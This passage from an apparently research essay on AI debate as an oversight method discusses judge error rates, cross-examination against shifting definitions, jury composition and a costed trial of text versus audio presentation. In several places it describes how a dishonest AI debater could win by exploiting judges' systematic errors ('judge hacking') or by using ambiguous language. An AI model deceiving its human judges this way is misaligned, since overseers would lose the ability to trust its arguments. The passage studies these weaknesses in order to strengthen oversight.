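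Both protocols assume that the judge answers the final questions correctly, but presentation can cause mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of true sub-claims because they are badly worded, and that one rejection loses the debate. After eleven checks, an honest Alice would lose 43% of the time. With 190 checks, even a 1% error rate would make her lose about 85% of the time. A practical version would need to tolerate some rejections, but this would make it easier to lie.

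*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies a protocol with one AI system and no opponent. The protocol works if a small fraction of wrong human answers can't change the result. The paper suggests making a task more robust by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer of several people. For errors caused by wording, rephrasing is better, because extra judges who read the same misleading sentence may make the same mistake.

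Short questions also remove context. A judge who sees only one step can't notice that "deception" meant something narrower at the beginning of the argument. In early experiments, human debaters could win by using ambiguous language, so Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved at an earlier point. That copy can't adjust its definition to suit what came later. AISI notes that more recent human trials haven't used cross-examination. Testing it with people would require careful design, because researchers can't fully restore a human debater's earlier state of mind.

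Combining the answers is a further problem. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on a rule for this, such as a majority vote of the papers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that there is no such rule for safety evidence when many pieces rest on the same assumption. Splitting may therefore help most with the factual steps in a safety assessment, but someone would still have to judge the assessment as a whole.

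### Mixed panels and confidence

According to Carro and colleagues, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors, which they call judge hacking, and that varied juries might reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel and found that a majority vote of people's separate verdicts after a debate was right 62.5% of the time. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%.

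Individual judges in roughly the same pool were right 61.3% of the time, so the gain from voting was small. If three judges made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 67% of the time. The percentages imply that there were only 72 groups, which is too few to tell whether the judges' errors were independent.

Adding judges makes a majority vote less accurate when presentation misleads most of them. In the last row of the model's table, the credence in the right answer is 0.43. If 43% of judges chose correctly in that situation, a majority vote of three judges would be right 40% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 judges about 8% of the time.

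AI judges on the same panel also tend to make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single model. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, seven-judge panels drawn from up to five models improved from 58% to 64% after discussion, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 51% to 48%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models.

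When presentation causes judges' errors, varying what the judges see may be more useful than varying who they are. Half the panel could read Alice first and half Bob first, or some judges could read the original prose and others an edited version. If only the original prose is misleading, the judges who read the edited version provide a check. Having some judges listen to the arguments just for variety would make little sense, because listening may lower their accuracy.

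Judges' confidence could help decide which verdicts need more work. Among Carro and colleagues' debate judges, those who gave a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and kept just 28% of the verdicts. An organisation could send verdicts below the threshold to experts, at a considerable cost. It would need to test this rule in consultancy before using it there.

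### A trial of presentation

The missing experiment would give people the same AI debates in different forms and measure how often they choose the right answer. Four groups would be enough to separate the effect of a voice from the effect of pacing:

| Group | What judges receive | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Self-paced text | The whole transcript, with free rereading | The standard for the other groups |
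| Timed text | Each sentence appears at speaking speed, then disappears | With self-paced text, to measure the effect of pacing |
| Plain recording | Two synthetic voices, with no pause button | With timed text, to measure the effect of speech |
| Flexible recording | The same voices, with pause, rewind and a transcript | With the plain recording, to see whether control helps |

Each debate should appear in all four groups, so that an unusually easy question can't favour one medium. The researchers should also randomise which side speaks first in each debate. They could use questions about texts that only the debaters can read, as in the earlier trials, along with technical questions that have known answers.

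To measure f as well as e, the researchers would prepare three versions of every debate, with the same claims in each. The correct side would have more fluent prose in the first version, the incorrect side would in the second, and both sides would be equally fluent in the third. Judges would give a verdict and a probability, then answer questions about how the steps of the argument connect. The software would record how long the judges spent on each passage and what they reread.

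If each person gives one verdict, a trial needs about 355 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 70% to 60% at the 5% significance level. Detecting a drop from 70% to 65% takes about 1,370 per group. Earlier trials were too small to detect drops of this size reliably. Carro and colleagues based their minimum of 200 participants on a medium effect, about 0.5 standard deviations between two groups, but a drop from 70% to 60% is only about 0.21 on a comparable scale. Two groups the size of their debate and consultancy conditions would have had about a 28% chance of detecting it.

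Sixty debates in three versions, with two judges for each version in each medium, would give 360 judges per group and 1,440 altogether. With 5,000-word debates and ten minutes for instructions and questions, the judges would need about 960 hours in total. At $18 an hour, the rate Liu and colleagues paid, this would cost about $17,000. The larger study, which could detect a five-point drop, would take about 3,650 hours and cost about $66,000. Neither cost estimate includes platform fees or preparing the debates.

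The smaller experiment could also detect fairly modest effects of fluency. Across the four groups, 480 people would see each version, enough to detect a difference of about nine points between making the right side more fluent and making the wrong side more fluent. The equivalent difference in Liu and colleagues' experiment was about 17 points.

The researchers should choose one main comparison in advance, preferably self-paced text against the plain recording. If they treated the comparisons of self-paced text with all three alternatives as equally important, a standard correction for multiple tests would raise the required sample size from 355 to about 475 people per group.

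A later trial could add consultancy and compare the medium's effect there with its effect in debate, to test whether debate cancels shifts that are common to both sides. Detecting a ten-point difference between those two effects would require roughly 2,800 people in total, about four times as many as detecting a ten-point drop between two groups.
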